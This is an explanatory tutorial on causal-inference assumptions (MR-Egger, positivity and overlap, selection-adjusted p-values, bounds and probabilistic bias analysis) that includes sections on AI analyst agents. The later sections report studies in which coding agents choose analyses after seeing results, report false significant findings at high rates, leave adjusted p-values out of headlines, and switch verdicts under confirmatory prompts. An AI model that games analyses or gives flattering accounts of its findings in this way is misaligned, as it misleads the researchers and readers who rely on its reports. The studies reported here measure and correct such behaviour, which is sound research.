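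MR-Egger works only under the InSIDE assumption that the variants' direct effects on the outcome are unrelated to how strongly they affect the trait. Suppose the true effect is 1, and three variants raise the trait by 1, 2 and 3 units. If each also raises the outcome directly by 2, their associations with the outcome are 3, 4 and 5, and MR-Egger gives an intercept of 2 and the correct slope of 1. But if the direct effects are 1, 2 and 3, perhaps because all three variants act through the same confounder, the associations are 2, 4 and 6. MR-Egger then gives an intercept of zero, which suggests no pleiotropy, and a slope of 2, twice the true effect.

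*Interpreting findings from Mendelian randomization using the MR-Egger method* cites simulations in which MR-Egger was more biased than the standard method when variants acted through one confounder. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* calls MR-Egger fragile and often low in statistical power, but says trying a different kind of assumption is still worthwhile. An AI analyst that reports "MR-Egger found no evidence of pleiotropy" should also explain why the InSIDE assumption is plausible for these variants.

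Many published papers give no argument for their instruments. Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025), in *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, counted about 16,000 Mendelian randomization papers in PubMed by mid-2025. They inspected roughly a hundred of the newest and found signs of low quality in the large majority, such as little reason to study the chosen variables. Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden (2025), in *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One*, report that the journal received nearly 1,800 Mendelian randomization submissions in 2024.

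Automation has made this easier. Hemani and colleagues point to free software that is linked to large genetic databases and can run a basic analysis in minutes. One such platform grew from about 20,000 annual users in 2020 to 150,000 in 2025. Searches per user also rose sharply, which may mean people try many pairs of variables until one is significant. The software probably prevents simple coding errors, but it will also produce a technically valid analysis of a nonsensical question. Hemani and colleagues also blame pressure to publish and paper mills, which are companies that sell ready-made papers.

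They add that people now combine these tools with language models to produce whole papers with little expertise. They do not measure how many papers are produced this way, and they say editors may struggle to tell whether an individual or a paper mill used the AI. Language models therefore seem to have recently sped up a problem with older causes. Their role will probably grow, since *MR-MAS* describes a system of AI agents that performs Mendelian randomisation from start to finish.

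Journals have responded by screening submissions. Both the *European Journal of Epidemiology* and *PLOS One* require a STROBE-MR reporting checklist, and *PLOS One* also rejects papers whose findings have not been confirmed in a second dataset. Confirmation guards against chance findings but not pleiotropy, because a variant that affects the outcome through another trait will usually do so in the second dataset too.

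### Wording the statement

The argument for exclusion has to come from knowledge of the setting. *Instrumental Variables* recommends considering always-takers and never-takers separately. For the clinics, that means asking what else a high-prescribing clinic does for patients who would get the drug anywhere, such as adjusting the dose more carefully, and what it does for patients who would never get it. A statement for the blood-pressure study might read:

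> "The estimate of five fewer deaths per hundred patients applies to the roughly one patient in five whose prescription depends on the clinic. It assumes that high-prescribing clinics affect survival only by prescribing this drug more often. The data cannot confirm this, and the clinics could affect survival in at least three other ways. They also give statins to 3 more patients per hundred. If statins save one life a year per hundred users, which is a guess, this would lower deaths by 0.03 percentage points. The clinics may also follow patients more closely. Among patients with normal blood pressure, who never get the drug, 2.3% die at these clinics, compared with 2.5% elsewhere. Depending on how that difference carries over to patients with high blood pressure, better care could lower their deaths by 0.2 to about 1 point. The third possible route is referrals to specialists, which the records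 do not cover but the clinics could supply data on. If these routes together lower deaths by 0.64 points, the result is no longer statistically significant. At 0.8 points the drug saves one life per hundred, and at 1 point it saves none. Closer follow-up alone could lower deaths by that much, so this comparison does not establish that the drug saves lives."

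## Positivity: saying which people the estimate covers

Suppose that 200 of the 1,200 untreated patients in the blood-pressure study have severe kidney disease, and that doctors never give such patients the drug. Sixty of the 200 (30%) die within the year. The overall death rates are still 10% for treated patients and 15% for untreated patients, but part of the gap now comes from these 200 patients. Without them, 120 of 1,000 untreated patients die, or 12%. The estimated effect among the 2,200 eligible patients is then −2 percentage points instead of −5, and its 95% confidence interval, −4.6 to +0.6, includes zero.

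Positivity fails here because the kidney patients had no chance of getting the drug, so no one in the records shows how they would fare on it. Leaving them out gives a sound comparison but changes the question from how the drug affects all patients to how it affects eligible patients.

### What the records allow for all 2,400 patients

The average effect for everyone is the death rate if all 2,400 took the drug, minus the rate if none did. The second rate is computable. Without the drug, 12% of the 2,200 eligible patients would die (264) along with the 60 kidney patients, 324 in all. With the drug, 10% of the eligible patients would die (220), plus an unknown number *d* of the 200 kidney patients. The effect is therefore

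(220 + d − 324) / 2,400 = (d − 104) / 2,400.

| Kidney patients who would die on the drug | Average effect for all 2,400 |
| --- | --- |
| None | −4.3 points |
| 56 (28%, the same 2-point benefit as everyone else) | −2.0 |
| 60 (30%, no effect on them) | −1.8 |
| 80 (40%) | −1.0 |
| 104 (52%) | 0 |
| All 200 | +4.0 |

This calculation drops only positivity. It still assumes consistency, no interference and unconfoundedness given kidney disease, and it uses the fact that a death rate lies between 0 and 100%. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) derives the general version, in which the range is as wide as the share of people without overlap. Here that is 200 of 2,400, or 8.3 points, compared with 100 points for the bounds that also drop unconfoundedness. Unlike those bounds, this range can exclude zero. With 50 kidney patients instead of 200 and the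 same death rates, it would run from −2.6 to −0.4 points, before allowing for sampling error.

The table also shows that the drug would have to raise the kidney patients' death rate from 30% to 52% to cancel the benefit to everyone else. A kidney specialist can say whether that is plausible.

### Structural violations and chance gaps

The kidney patients are an example of a *structural* violation, because a medical rule keeps the drug from them. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives a similar case: guidelines rule out clot-dissolving treatment for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. In a *chance* violation, patients of some kind could have received either option, but all such patients in this sample happened to receive the same one.

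An empty cell in a table can mean that a combination of traits and treatment never occurs, or that the sample missed it. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) gives an example in which all 15 people with one combination of traits got the treatment. Perhaps nobody like them can go without it, or perhaps 1% do and the sample missed them. Even if doctors gave a drug to 1% of kidney patients, a sample of 200 would include no treated patients 13% of the time. An AI analyst has to settle the question by consulting a treatment guideline or a clinician, and should name the source.

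A larger sample tends to fill chance gaps, at least when the covariates are few and have few levels, but it does not fix a structural violation. Schnitzer and Talbot (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, trace structural violations to a badly defined target population, possibly one that lacks an exclusion criterion, and hold that no statistical procedure can fix them. If no doctor would prescribe the drug to a patient, it is also unclear what "the outcome on the drug" refers to, or at what dose, a difficulty that *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls philosophical.

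### Why more controls can make overlap worse

If the records had no column for kidney disease, every patient would appear to have a 50% chance of treatment. Positivity would seem to hold, unconfoundedness would fail, and the estimate would be −5. Adding the column makes unconfoundedness more plausible but reveals that positivity fails. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes this tension as general, because the more an analyst knows about patients, the better those facts predict who got treated.

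Part of the problem is sparse data. Twenty yes-or-no covariates define more than a million kinds of patient, and 2,400 people can represent very few of them. But D'Amour and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, overlap becomes a stronger assumption as covariates are added. Suppose every patient's chance of treatment lies between 10% and 90%, as many methods require in some form. Then no rule can predict treatment with more than 90% accuracy, so a rule that gets 95% right disproves the assumption. The treated and untreated groups must also be very similar. If they are equal in size and there are 100 covariates unrelated to one another, the average difference between the groups' means can be at most 0.27 standard deviations per covariate. With 10,000 covariates, the limit is 0.027. Otherwise, many small differences would add up to a near-perfect prediction of treatment.

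An AI analyst can easily put every available column into a model, so it should be able to justify each one. A covariate that predicts treatment but is otherwise unrelated to death, such as a valid instrument, removes no confounding and worsens overlap.

### What the checks catch and miss

*Three Routes to One Answer* (2026), a tutorial on effect estimation, puts the overlap check before the choice of method, because no method can make up for a missing comparison group. The check usually starts with the *propensity score*, the probability of treatment given the measured covariates. Analysts estimate it with a model and plot its distribution among treated and untreated patients. In the kidney example, 200 untreated patients have a score of 0 and everyone else has a score of about 0.55, so the plot clearly shows that those 200 have no treated counterparts.

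Many methods weight each patient by one over the probability of the option the patient received. A very large weight is a warning that one patient is standing in for many others, as happens when a treated patient is of a kind that is rarely treated. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a patient's weight, is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give the same precision.

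These two summaries have a serious flaw, because they reveal a problem when very few patients of some kind took the drug but not when none did. Suppose two of the 1,200 treated patients had severe kidney disease. Each would stand in for 101 people, the effective size of the treated group would fall from 1,200 to about 240, and the death of either patient would move the estimate by 4.2 points. The problem would be obvious. But if no kidney patient took the drug, no patient has a large weight. The 200 kidney patients each have a weight of 1, since they were certain to go untreated, and the effective sizes of 1,200 and 1,140 show no problem. The weighted estimate is −4.3 points, the most favourable end of the range, because the formula adds no deaths on the drug for those 200 people. Programs that rescale the weights within each treatment group would give −3.5, which compares eligible patients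 on the drug with a mixture of eligible and ineligible patients off it.

A plot of scores also does not show who the isolated patients are. Schnitzer and Talbot search for them with decision trees, which split patients by their recorded traits. In the example, one branch would hold 200 people with severe kidney disease, none of them treated. For treatments that come in doses, *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) describes a diagnostic that shows, for each patient, how well the data support the chosen estimand.

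The model used to estimate the score can hide the fact that everyone in a group received the same option. For the 15 people in the example by Zivich and colleagues, a logistic regression without an interaction term puts the chance of treatment at about 94%, although all of them were treated. A random forest, a more flexible method, gives a similar figure if each of its final groups must hold at least 10 people. With a minimum of five, it estimates no chance of going untreated, and the weighting formula divides by zero. Whether the problem shows up can therefore depend on a setting that few readers would see. *Regression and Causality* (2020) adds that checks can miss combinations of covariates that are absent from the data. If the study had enrolled no kidney patients, every plot would look fine, and a reader might still apply the result to them.

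### Remedies that change the question

*Trimming* removes patients with extreme propensity scores, often those below 0.1 or above 0.9. Xu (2026), in *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference*, traces this cutoff to work by Crump and colleagues on finding the group whose effect the data can estimate most precisely. That group may not be the one a doctor is asking about. *Overlap weights* instead reduce patients' influence gradually, weighting each treated patient by the probability of going untreated and each untreated patient by the probability of treatment. The kidney patients therefore get zero weight. Both methods give −2 here, the effect among eligible patients.

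When a drug's effect varies between patients, two estimates that cover different patients can differ and both be correct. Suppose half of all patients are robust and half are frail. Doctors treat 50% of the robust patients and 5% of the frail ones, and the drug saves 1 in every 100 robust patients who take it and 6 in every 100 frail patients who do.

| Method | Who counts | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
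| Average over everyone | Both groups equally | −3.5 points |
| Overlap weights | Robust patients about five times as much as frail ones | −1.8 |
| Trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 | Robust patients only | −1.0 |

*Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) likewise notes that both remedies change the estimand if effects vary. Susmann and colleagues object that the new population can also be hard to describe. Clinicians can't recognise "patients with scores between 0.1 and 0.9", so an AI analyst should translate the cutoff into traits, such as "patients without severe kidney disease".

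Sometimes the right question from the start is the narrower one of how the drug affected, on average, the people who took it. Answering it requires only that each of them has untreated counterparts, as D'Amour and colleagues note, so the absence of treated kidney patients doesn't matter.

*Extrapolation* keeps the original question and adds an assumption about the missing people. A linear model that gives the kidney patients the same 2-point benefit as everyone else yields an effect of −2.0 for all 2,400. A logistic model that gives them the same odds ratio yields −2.2. The agreement is not reassuring, because both models are built on the assumption that the drug helps these patients, and doctors may withhold it because it harms them. Extrapolation is easier to defend when a gap arises by chance. If no 55-year-old took the drug but many people aged 54 and 56 did, fitting a smooth curve through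 age requires only a modest assumption.

Analysts also cap extreme weights. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* warns that capping makes estimates more stable but may increase their bias.

### A number with no warning

Ordinary regression makes the gap especially easy to miss. A linear regression of death on the drug and kidney disease runs without an error message, gives an estimate of −2, and lists 2,400 observations, although 200 of them contribute nothing to that estimate. Without kidney disease in the model, the regression also runs without an error message and gives −5.

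In *Causal clarity in statistical software*, Korf, Van Geloven and colleagues (2025) reviewed popular causal-inference functions in R, SPSS, Stata and SAS. None printed the causal assumptions, and few gave relevant diagnostics by default. The researchers wrote a function that prints both, with the user's variable names filled in. In their example on quitting smoking, it prints propensity score ranges of 0.07 to 0.77 for people who quit and 0.03 to 0.65 for those who did not. They admit that users might paste such text into a paper without thinking about it.

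Researchers omit positivity more often than unconfoundedness. In a review of 79 causal studies of intensive care, *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* found that 54 did not mention positivity, while 25 did not mention unconfoundedness. Only 20 reported checking positivity. The models that Zhang and Coston tested often named no assumptions. An AI analyst has less reason to skip positivity than unconfoundedness, because the data cannot reveal hidden confounding, but the analyst can count patients, plot scores and search for empty subgroups in seconds.

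Skipping the overlap check can produce a misleading estimate. Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, describe a Netflix analysis of whether a new type of entertainment keeps subscribers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone from a written plan, ran a linear regression and returned a polished report. The same model then worked through a fixed notebook that checks overlap and drops observations with propensity scores outside 0.1 to 0.9, and its new estimate was 25% as large. Early users of a new offering are unusual, and the vast majority of observations had a minuscule estimated chance of being among them. The drop doesn't cleanly measure bias, because the two analyses used different methods and the trimmed one covers only the minority with a real chance of trying the product. The workflow therefore requires a "critic",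 a separate role for the model, to flag the change of estimand.

The critic can also refuse to approve a result. Chou and colleagues ran the workflow on disguised versions of LaLonde's job-training data, for which a randomised experiment gives the true answer. For the comparison group with worse overlap, the critic withheld approval in 19 of 20 runs, and the median error was 52%, compared with 19% for the other group. Netflix was testing its own tool with a mid-range model that newer ones have overtaken, but the results show that an AI analyst can decline to certify an estimate when overlap is poor.

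### Synthetic patients

Some researchers use synthetic data to fill gaps in overlap instead of reporting them. In *A Technical Exploration of Causal Inference with Hybrid LLM Synthetic Data*, Kim, Xu and Lin (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write artificial patient records. In their simulation, records written entirely by GPT-2 were good for predicting outcomes but implied an effect of about 0.50, when the true effect was 0.42. Kim and colleagues therefore had GPT-2 write only the covariates and used separate models for treatment and outcome. To repair poor overlap, they matched patients who had extreme scores to similar synthetic ones. This moved one estimate from 0.17 to 0.36.

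In Xu's later paper, pairing cut the mean squared error of one standard estimator from 0.023 to 0.002 in simulated samples of 200 when the outcome model had additional information about outcomes. The error rose to 0.031 when that model learned only from the observed sample. Each setting had only five runs, so the individual figures are noisy, but patients generated by GPT-2 made all four estimators worse at all three sample sizes. The gains came from the extra outcome information, which an analyst with only observational records doesn't have.

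Kim and colleagues state that their method assumes the data are imbalanced but the true population is not. This means it assumes every gap is a chance gap, and Xu agrees that it cannot solve structural violations. It also assumes that the outcome model holds where there are no data, which is a less visible form of extrapolation. For the kidney patients, the outcome model would supply the value of *d*. If it predicted that 20% of them would die on the drug, the estimate for all 2,400 would be −2.7, and the records could not show that this was wrong. Generating 20,000 synthetic patients instead of 200 would narrow the confidence interval without adding any evidence. A current language model may well be able to draw on published research about how similar drugs affect damaged kidneys. If so, it should cite that research and state the death rate it assumes, so that a specialist can dispute it.

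### Wording the statement

Suppose, finally, that 25 of the eligible patients already take three other blood-pressure drugs. Doctors may add this one but rarely do, and none of the 25 got it. Three of them died, which is the same 12% as among other eligible untreated patients. A statement could then read:

> "Among patients whose doctors could prescribe this drug, it prevents an estimated two deaths per hundred within a year (95% interval: 4.6 prevented to 0.6 caused). The comparison covers 2,175 patients directly and extrapolates to 25 others who already take three blood-pressure drugs. None of those 25 received this drug, so the estimate assumes it would help them as much as the other eligible patients. Without that assumption, the estimate for eligible patients could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.1 deaths prevented per hundred. The analysis excludes 200 patients with severe kidney disease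 because the prescribing guideline rules the drug out for them, so the result should not be applied to them. For all 2,400 patients, with no assumption about how the drug would affect the 25 or the 200, the records are consistent with anything from 4.4 deaths prevented to 4.9 caused per hundred, even before sampling error. All these figures assume that eligible patients who took the drug and those who did not were otherwise at equal risk."

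## Uncertainty that the confidence interval leaves out

The 95% confidence interval for the blood-pressure drug runs from −7.6 to −2.4 percentage points. If researchers drew many samples of 2,400 patients from the same source and ran the same analysis on each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the number this analysis would give with unlimited data.

That definition leaves out uncertainty from how the analysis was chosen. An analyst who tries several analyses and reports the most striking one has not run "the same analysis" each time. The definition also leaves out identification uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the assumptions hold.

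### When an agent looks for a finding

Agents given the same data and question can reach different results. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses, and found sizeable differences in results because the agents chose different methods. Such differences only add noise if each agent chooses its method without regard to the results, but they become a bias if the choice depends on how the results look.

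Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how large that bias can get. They simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of its nine outcomes, each recorded after 6 and 12 months. The prompt asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and let it choose the outcome, participants and controls.

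A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so an analysis chosen in advance should give a significant result in about 5% of these trials. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%.

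The individual analyses were sound. When programs that Luna wrote for similar data were rerun on fresh datasets with no effects, they gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The distortion came from choosing among analyses after seeing their results.

Even a mild preference for low p-values can nearly double the false positive rate. Suppose there is no effect, and an agent that computes a p-value of p reports that analysis with probability 1 − p and otherwise reports a different one. It reports the first analysis half the time overall, but nearly always when p is tiny. Among the cases where it reports the first analysis, the share with a p-value of u or less is 2u − u². For u = 0.05 that is 9.75%, rather than the nominal 5%.

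### Correcting the p-value by replaying the agent

Nobody can write down a real agent's preference as a formula, but anyone can run the agent again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate the preference:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value, together with the program that computed it.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run that program on each. They sort the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as small as the original one (favourable) and the rest (unfavourable).
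3. A fresh copy of the agent gets each subsample with the original prompt and chooses its own analysis. The researchers record whether it picks the same one as before.
4. They compare how often it does so on favourable subsamples (a₁) and on unfavourable ones (a₀).

If p is the original p-value, the corrected one is

p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

When there is no effect, a result this strong appears in a share p of datasets. The numerator is therefore the share of datasets where the result is this strong and the agent reports it. The denominator is the share where the agent reports this analysis, whatever the result. If the agent ignores the results when deciding what to report, a₁ = a₀ and the p-value doesn't change.

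In one application, Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for a compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare, using survey data from 154,921 people in 46 countries. Luna tried six outcomes and led with support for government help for the unemployed, which had "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.0123). On random sets of 16 countries, Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable cases (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The corrected p-value is 0.030, so the finding is weaker than it first appeared but still significant.

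Across the simulated trials, the correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. In 102 datasets built from three published experiments, with shuffled or invented treatments, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%. The correction also misses more real effects. The corrected test detected a true effect 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the 5.1% figure required 640 replays for each analysis.

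An ordinary working session can easily break the method's conditions. The prompt must not depend on the data, so the correction does not cover a user who reads one result and then asks for another. The agent must describe its analysis accurately and return to the same analysis often enough for the repeats to be counted. In the simulated trials, 19 of 99 analyses never recurred in any replay, and Gunsilius and colleagues treated those as not significant. The agent's bias toward favourable results must also be at least as strong on small subsamples as on the full data. If it is weaker there, the correction is too small, and running more replays does not help.

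The correction does not account for a false identification assumption. It requires a test that would be valid if the agent had chosen it in advance, and it removes only the distortion caused by the agent's choice. Treatment was random in the simulations and placebo datasets, so confounding could not arise. For the blood-pressure drug, the p-value is about 0.0002. If an agent had been 19 times as likely to report this analysis when it looked this good, which was the median ratio in the simulated trials, the corrected p-value would be about 0.004. That is still strong evidence that death rates differ between treated and untreated patients, but frailty could produce the same difference even if the drug did nothing.

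### Why agents' own corrections fail

Agents often notice that they have run many tests and adjust for it themselves. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method does the same to the smallest p-value but adjusts the others less. GPT-6.1 Sol used Holm's method on data from fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Replaying the agent gave a p-value of 0.053.

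An adjustment for multiple testing is valid only if it covers every analysis the agent might report, listed before anyone sees the data. Sol counted only the tests it ran, and that number ranged from 6 to 194 on subsamples of the same data. This count can be too low because it omits analyses that Sol would have tried if the early results had looked different. The adjustment can also be too strict for an analysis that Sol would have chosen whatever the results. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect where Sol reported the same analysis, 30 results remained significant after Sol's own adjustments, compared with 39 after a correction based on how often Sol selected that analysis.

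Agents also tend not to report the adjusted p-value prominently. In the trials with no effects, Sol, Sonnet and Opus adjusted nearly all of their significant findings, and Luna adjusted 58%. But no agent returned the adjusted p-value as its headline result, and depending on the agent, only 7% to 25% of the write-ups of significant findings included it in their opening.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

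An agent can also change its conclusion without changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already analysed with the same data. Each agent did the whole task 20 times. With a neutral prompt, most of the agents' estimates had intervals that included zero, as did most of those from a random sample of 20 human teams. In 2 of its 20 runs, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, and Codex did so in 3 of its 20.

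The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were negative and significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Its verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts to missing decision rules. Such a rule might specify in advance that the hypothesis counts as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under the confirmatory instruction, 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule, compared with 9 under the neutral prompt. Judging by their counts, though, having a rule seems to have given little protection. Even if all 12 confirmatory runs without a rule reached a favourable verdict, 6 of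 the 8 with one must have too. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule reached a favourable verdict.

Claude Code was following the user's instruction, so the write-up would not mislead that user, but it could mislead anyone who received it without the prompt.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that instructions can shift the reported results as well as the verdicts. They ran four older models from Anthropic and Alibaba 4,946 times on three datasets, and specified the estimand each time. They used five prompts, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging a search for significance. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extreme prompts, depending on the dataset. On two of the three datasets, the prompts that asked for confirmation also produced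 smaller p-values. A second AI system read every transcript and rejected a third of the runs as invalid, including 57% of those with the most aggressive prompt. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in support but did not close it.

The 66-point gap came from a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers. Random assignment removes most doubt about confounding, but researchers can still search through many possible analyses.

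These two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues pooled every estimate from a run (53 on average for Claude Code), and that pool can stay the same even when the agent changes which estimate it puts first. Bertran and colleagues recorded only the main result of each run. The two studies also used different models and data. On Bertran and colleagues' third dataset, an American election survey, p-values hardly depended on the prompt, which is closer to what Alizadeh and colleagues found.

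In both studies, merely telling an agent what the user believes had little effect. Miao and colleagues had earlier found that agents given pro- and anti-immigration personas reported results that matched those personas. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. Luna's false findings in the simulated trials show that a model unaffected by a persona can still favour significant results.

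Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, removed the search. They gave one language model, which they do not name, one of four fixed summaries of results and asked what the results showed. The summaries described a real effect, an apparent effect caused by a confounder, a well-measured absence of effect, and a study too small to tell. Four prompts asked for a neutral reading, an honest one, a brutally critical one, or the strongest possible case that the findings mattered. They ran each combination of summary and prompt 30 times, for 480 responses, and a language model judged whether each response misstated what the data showed.

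| What the data showed | Neutral | Honest | Brutally critical | Seeking significance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Confounded result | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Well-measured absence of effect | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

Most of the responses behind the 100% figure declined to claim an effect but called the result a credible finding of no effect, which so small a study cannot establish. Balani and Panda found only 5 responses in 480 that made a result look better than it was. The model they tested had a single summary to interpret, whereas Claude Code in Alizadeh and colleagues' study could choose from dozens of its own estimates.

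The 97% is a reason to be wary of asking for harsh criticism as a way to get honest uncertainty, because the model rejected a real effect. The row of zeros for the confounded result is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers had measured the confounder, which was the length of the texts under study, and the summary marked the result as failing the check for it. A hidden cause such as frailty would not be marked in the summary.

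Balani and Panda also describe *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that gave two agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The experiment combined two ways of presenting the research with four levels of pressure. Both agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. When the prompt instead presented the search as a way to report uncertainty, both searched systematically through specifications. They inflated the results by an amount that depended on how many choices the study's design left open.

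That may explain why Asher and colleagues saw refusals while Gunsilius and colleagues saw false findings in more than half of their simulated trials. Those trials offered 18 outcome measures and a free choice of participants, and the prompt never used the word "significant". Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the smallest of about 30 p-values on the minimum-wage data, where the question and design were specified, but it reported a false finding 74% of the time in the simulated trials.

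A model's refusal in one setting is poor evidence of what it will do in another. An AI analyst should say how many analyses it ran and whether it chose the main one before seeing results. Bertran and colleagues also want AI-written analyses to include the exact prompts and the range of results from other reasonable choices.

### Manski's objection to certitude

An analyst who ran a single analysis, chosen in advance, would still not know whether the untreated patients were frailer. Charles Manski, who worked out the bounds that hold with no assumption about who was treated, uses the term *law of decreasing credibility* for the principle that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Analysts can make an answer more precise by assuming more, but fewer readers will have reason to believe it.

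In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), Manski argued that policy analysts routinely hide this trade-off by giving exact answers based on poorly supported assumptions. In March 2010, for example, the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that health-care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Manski also described two studies of cocaine policy from the 1990s. One concluded that treating heavy users was the most cost-effective approach, and the other favoured disrupting supply abroad. Both presented their conclusions with confidence, but the conclusions differed largely because the studies used different assumptions.

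Manski recommends reporting what follows from weak assumptions as well as strong ones. Weak assumptions often give answers too wide to use. For example, a range of 100 points for the blood-pressure drug is useless to a doctor. But there are many options between assuming that treatment was as good as randomly assigned and assuming nothing about how it was assigned.

One way to describe those positions is to limit how different the two groups could be. Let k be the largest ratio by which their death rates could differ if both had the same treatment. Untreated patients would then have died at a rate between 10%/k and 10% × k if they had taken the drug, and treated patients at a rate between 15%/k and 15% × k without it. Since each group is half of the 2,400, the least favourable average effect is

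½ × 10% × (1 + k) − ½ × 15% × (1 + 1/k),

and exchanging k and 1/k gives the most favourable one. For each k, the last column of this table runs from the lowest to the highest 95% limit for any effect in the range.

| Largest hidden difference in risk | Possible effects, in points | With sampling uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (k = 1) | −5 | −7.6 to −2.4 |
| k = 1.2 | −7.3 to −2.8 | −10.0 to −0.1 |
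| k = 1.5 | −10.4 to 0 | −13.3 to +2.7 |
| No limit | −52.5 to +47.5 | −53.8 to +48.8 |

The bounding factor behind the E-value limits k to 1.2 for a trait that is 1.5 times as common in one group and doubles the risk of death, and to 1.5 for a trait that is twice as common and triples the risk. Readers who think doctors paid little attention to frailty can therefore use the second row, where the drug still appears to save lives, though only just. Those who think frailty mattered a great deal can use the third, where the drug may do nothing.

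An AI analyst that prints only the first row makes this choice for its readers. A larger study would not remove the need to choose, because even with 240,000 patients the interval in the second row would shrink only to −7.6 to −2.5.

The choice of rows can be abused in the same way as the choice of analysis. The result stops being significant at a k of about 1.21, so an agent could make the finding look robust by stopping at 1.2 and calling that the largest plausible violation. The analyst should use outside evidence to set the limits before computing the results.

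### Putting a distribution on the bias

A limit such as k = 1.2 allows any hidden difference up to 1.2 but rules out one of 1.21, and nobody believes the cutoff is that sharp. *Probabilistic bias analysis*, a method from epidemiology, replaces the limit with a probability distribution that gives more weight to more plausible differences.

The analyst starts with distributions for how common frailty is in each group and how much it raises the risk of death. A computer draws a value from each. In one draw, 50% of untreated and 30% of treated patients might be frail, and frailty might double the risk. If both groups had the same treatment, the untreated would die at (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.3) = 1.15 times the rate of the treated. Multiplying the observed risk ratio of 0.67 by 1.15 gives a corrected ratio of 0.77. The computer adds a random amount for sampling error and repeats the procedure thousands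 of times. The middle 95% of the corrected ratios form an interval that includes both sampling error and uncertainty about frailty.

The result depends heavily on the starting distributions. In the next table, three analysts put a distribution directly on the hidden ratio, which was 1.15 in that draw, instead of using separate draws. They are equally confident but disagree about how much sicker the untreated patients were.

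| Belief about the hidden ratio (95% range) | Corrected risk ratio (95% range) | Probability that the drug prevents deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (0.83 to 1.20) | 0.67 (0.50 to 0.88) | over 99% |
| 1.2 (1.00 to 1.44) | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.06) | 94% |
| 1.4 (1.17 to 1.68) | 0.93 (0.70 to 1.24) | 68% |

More data will not bring analysts with different starting beliefs into agreement here, as it would in many problems, because every value of the hidden ratio fits the records equally well if the analyst has no other information about the drug's effect. With 240,000 patients, the second analyst's range would narrow to 0.67 to 0.96 and the third's to 0.78 to 1.12, but they would still disagree about whether the drug might be useless.

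Epidemiologists and statisticians therefore dispute whether these distributions belong in an analysis. Sander Greenland argued for them in a 2005 paper, *Multiple-Bias Modelling for Analysis of Observational Data*. He pointed out that the conventional analysis amounts to being certain that the bias is zero, so it is not neutral. Almost any honest distribution would improve on that, and writing it down lets others criticise it.

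Manski's law is an argument against using a distribution, which is a stronger assumption than a limit because it also specifies how likely each value below the limit is. If the distribution is a guess, the 95% range describes the analyst's beliefs, but readers may mistake it for an ordinary confidence interval. On this view, the analyst should report the range of possible effects and let readers weight the values if they have grounds to. But readers seldom know more about the patients than the analyst does, and many will settle on the middle of the range, which is also a guess.

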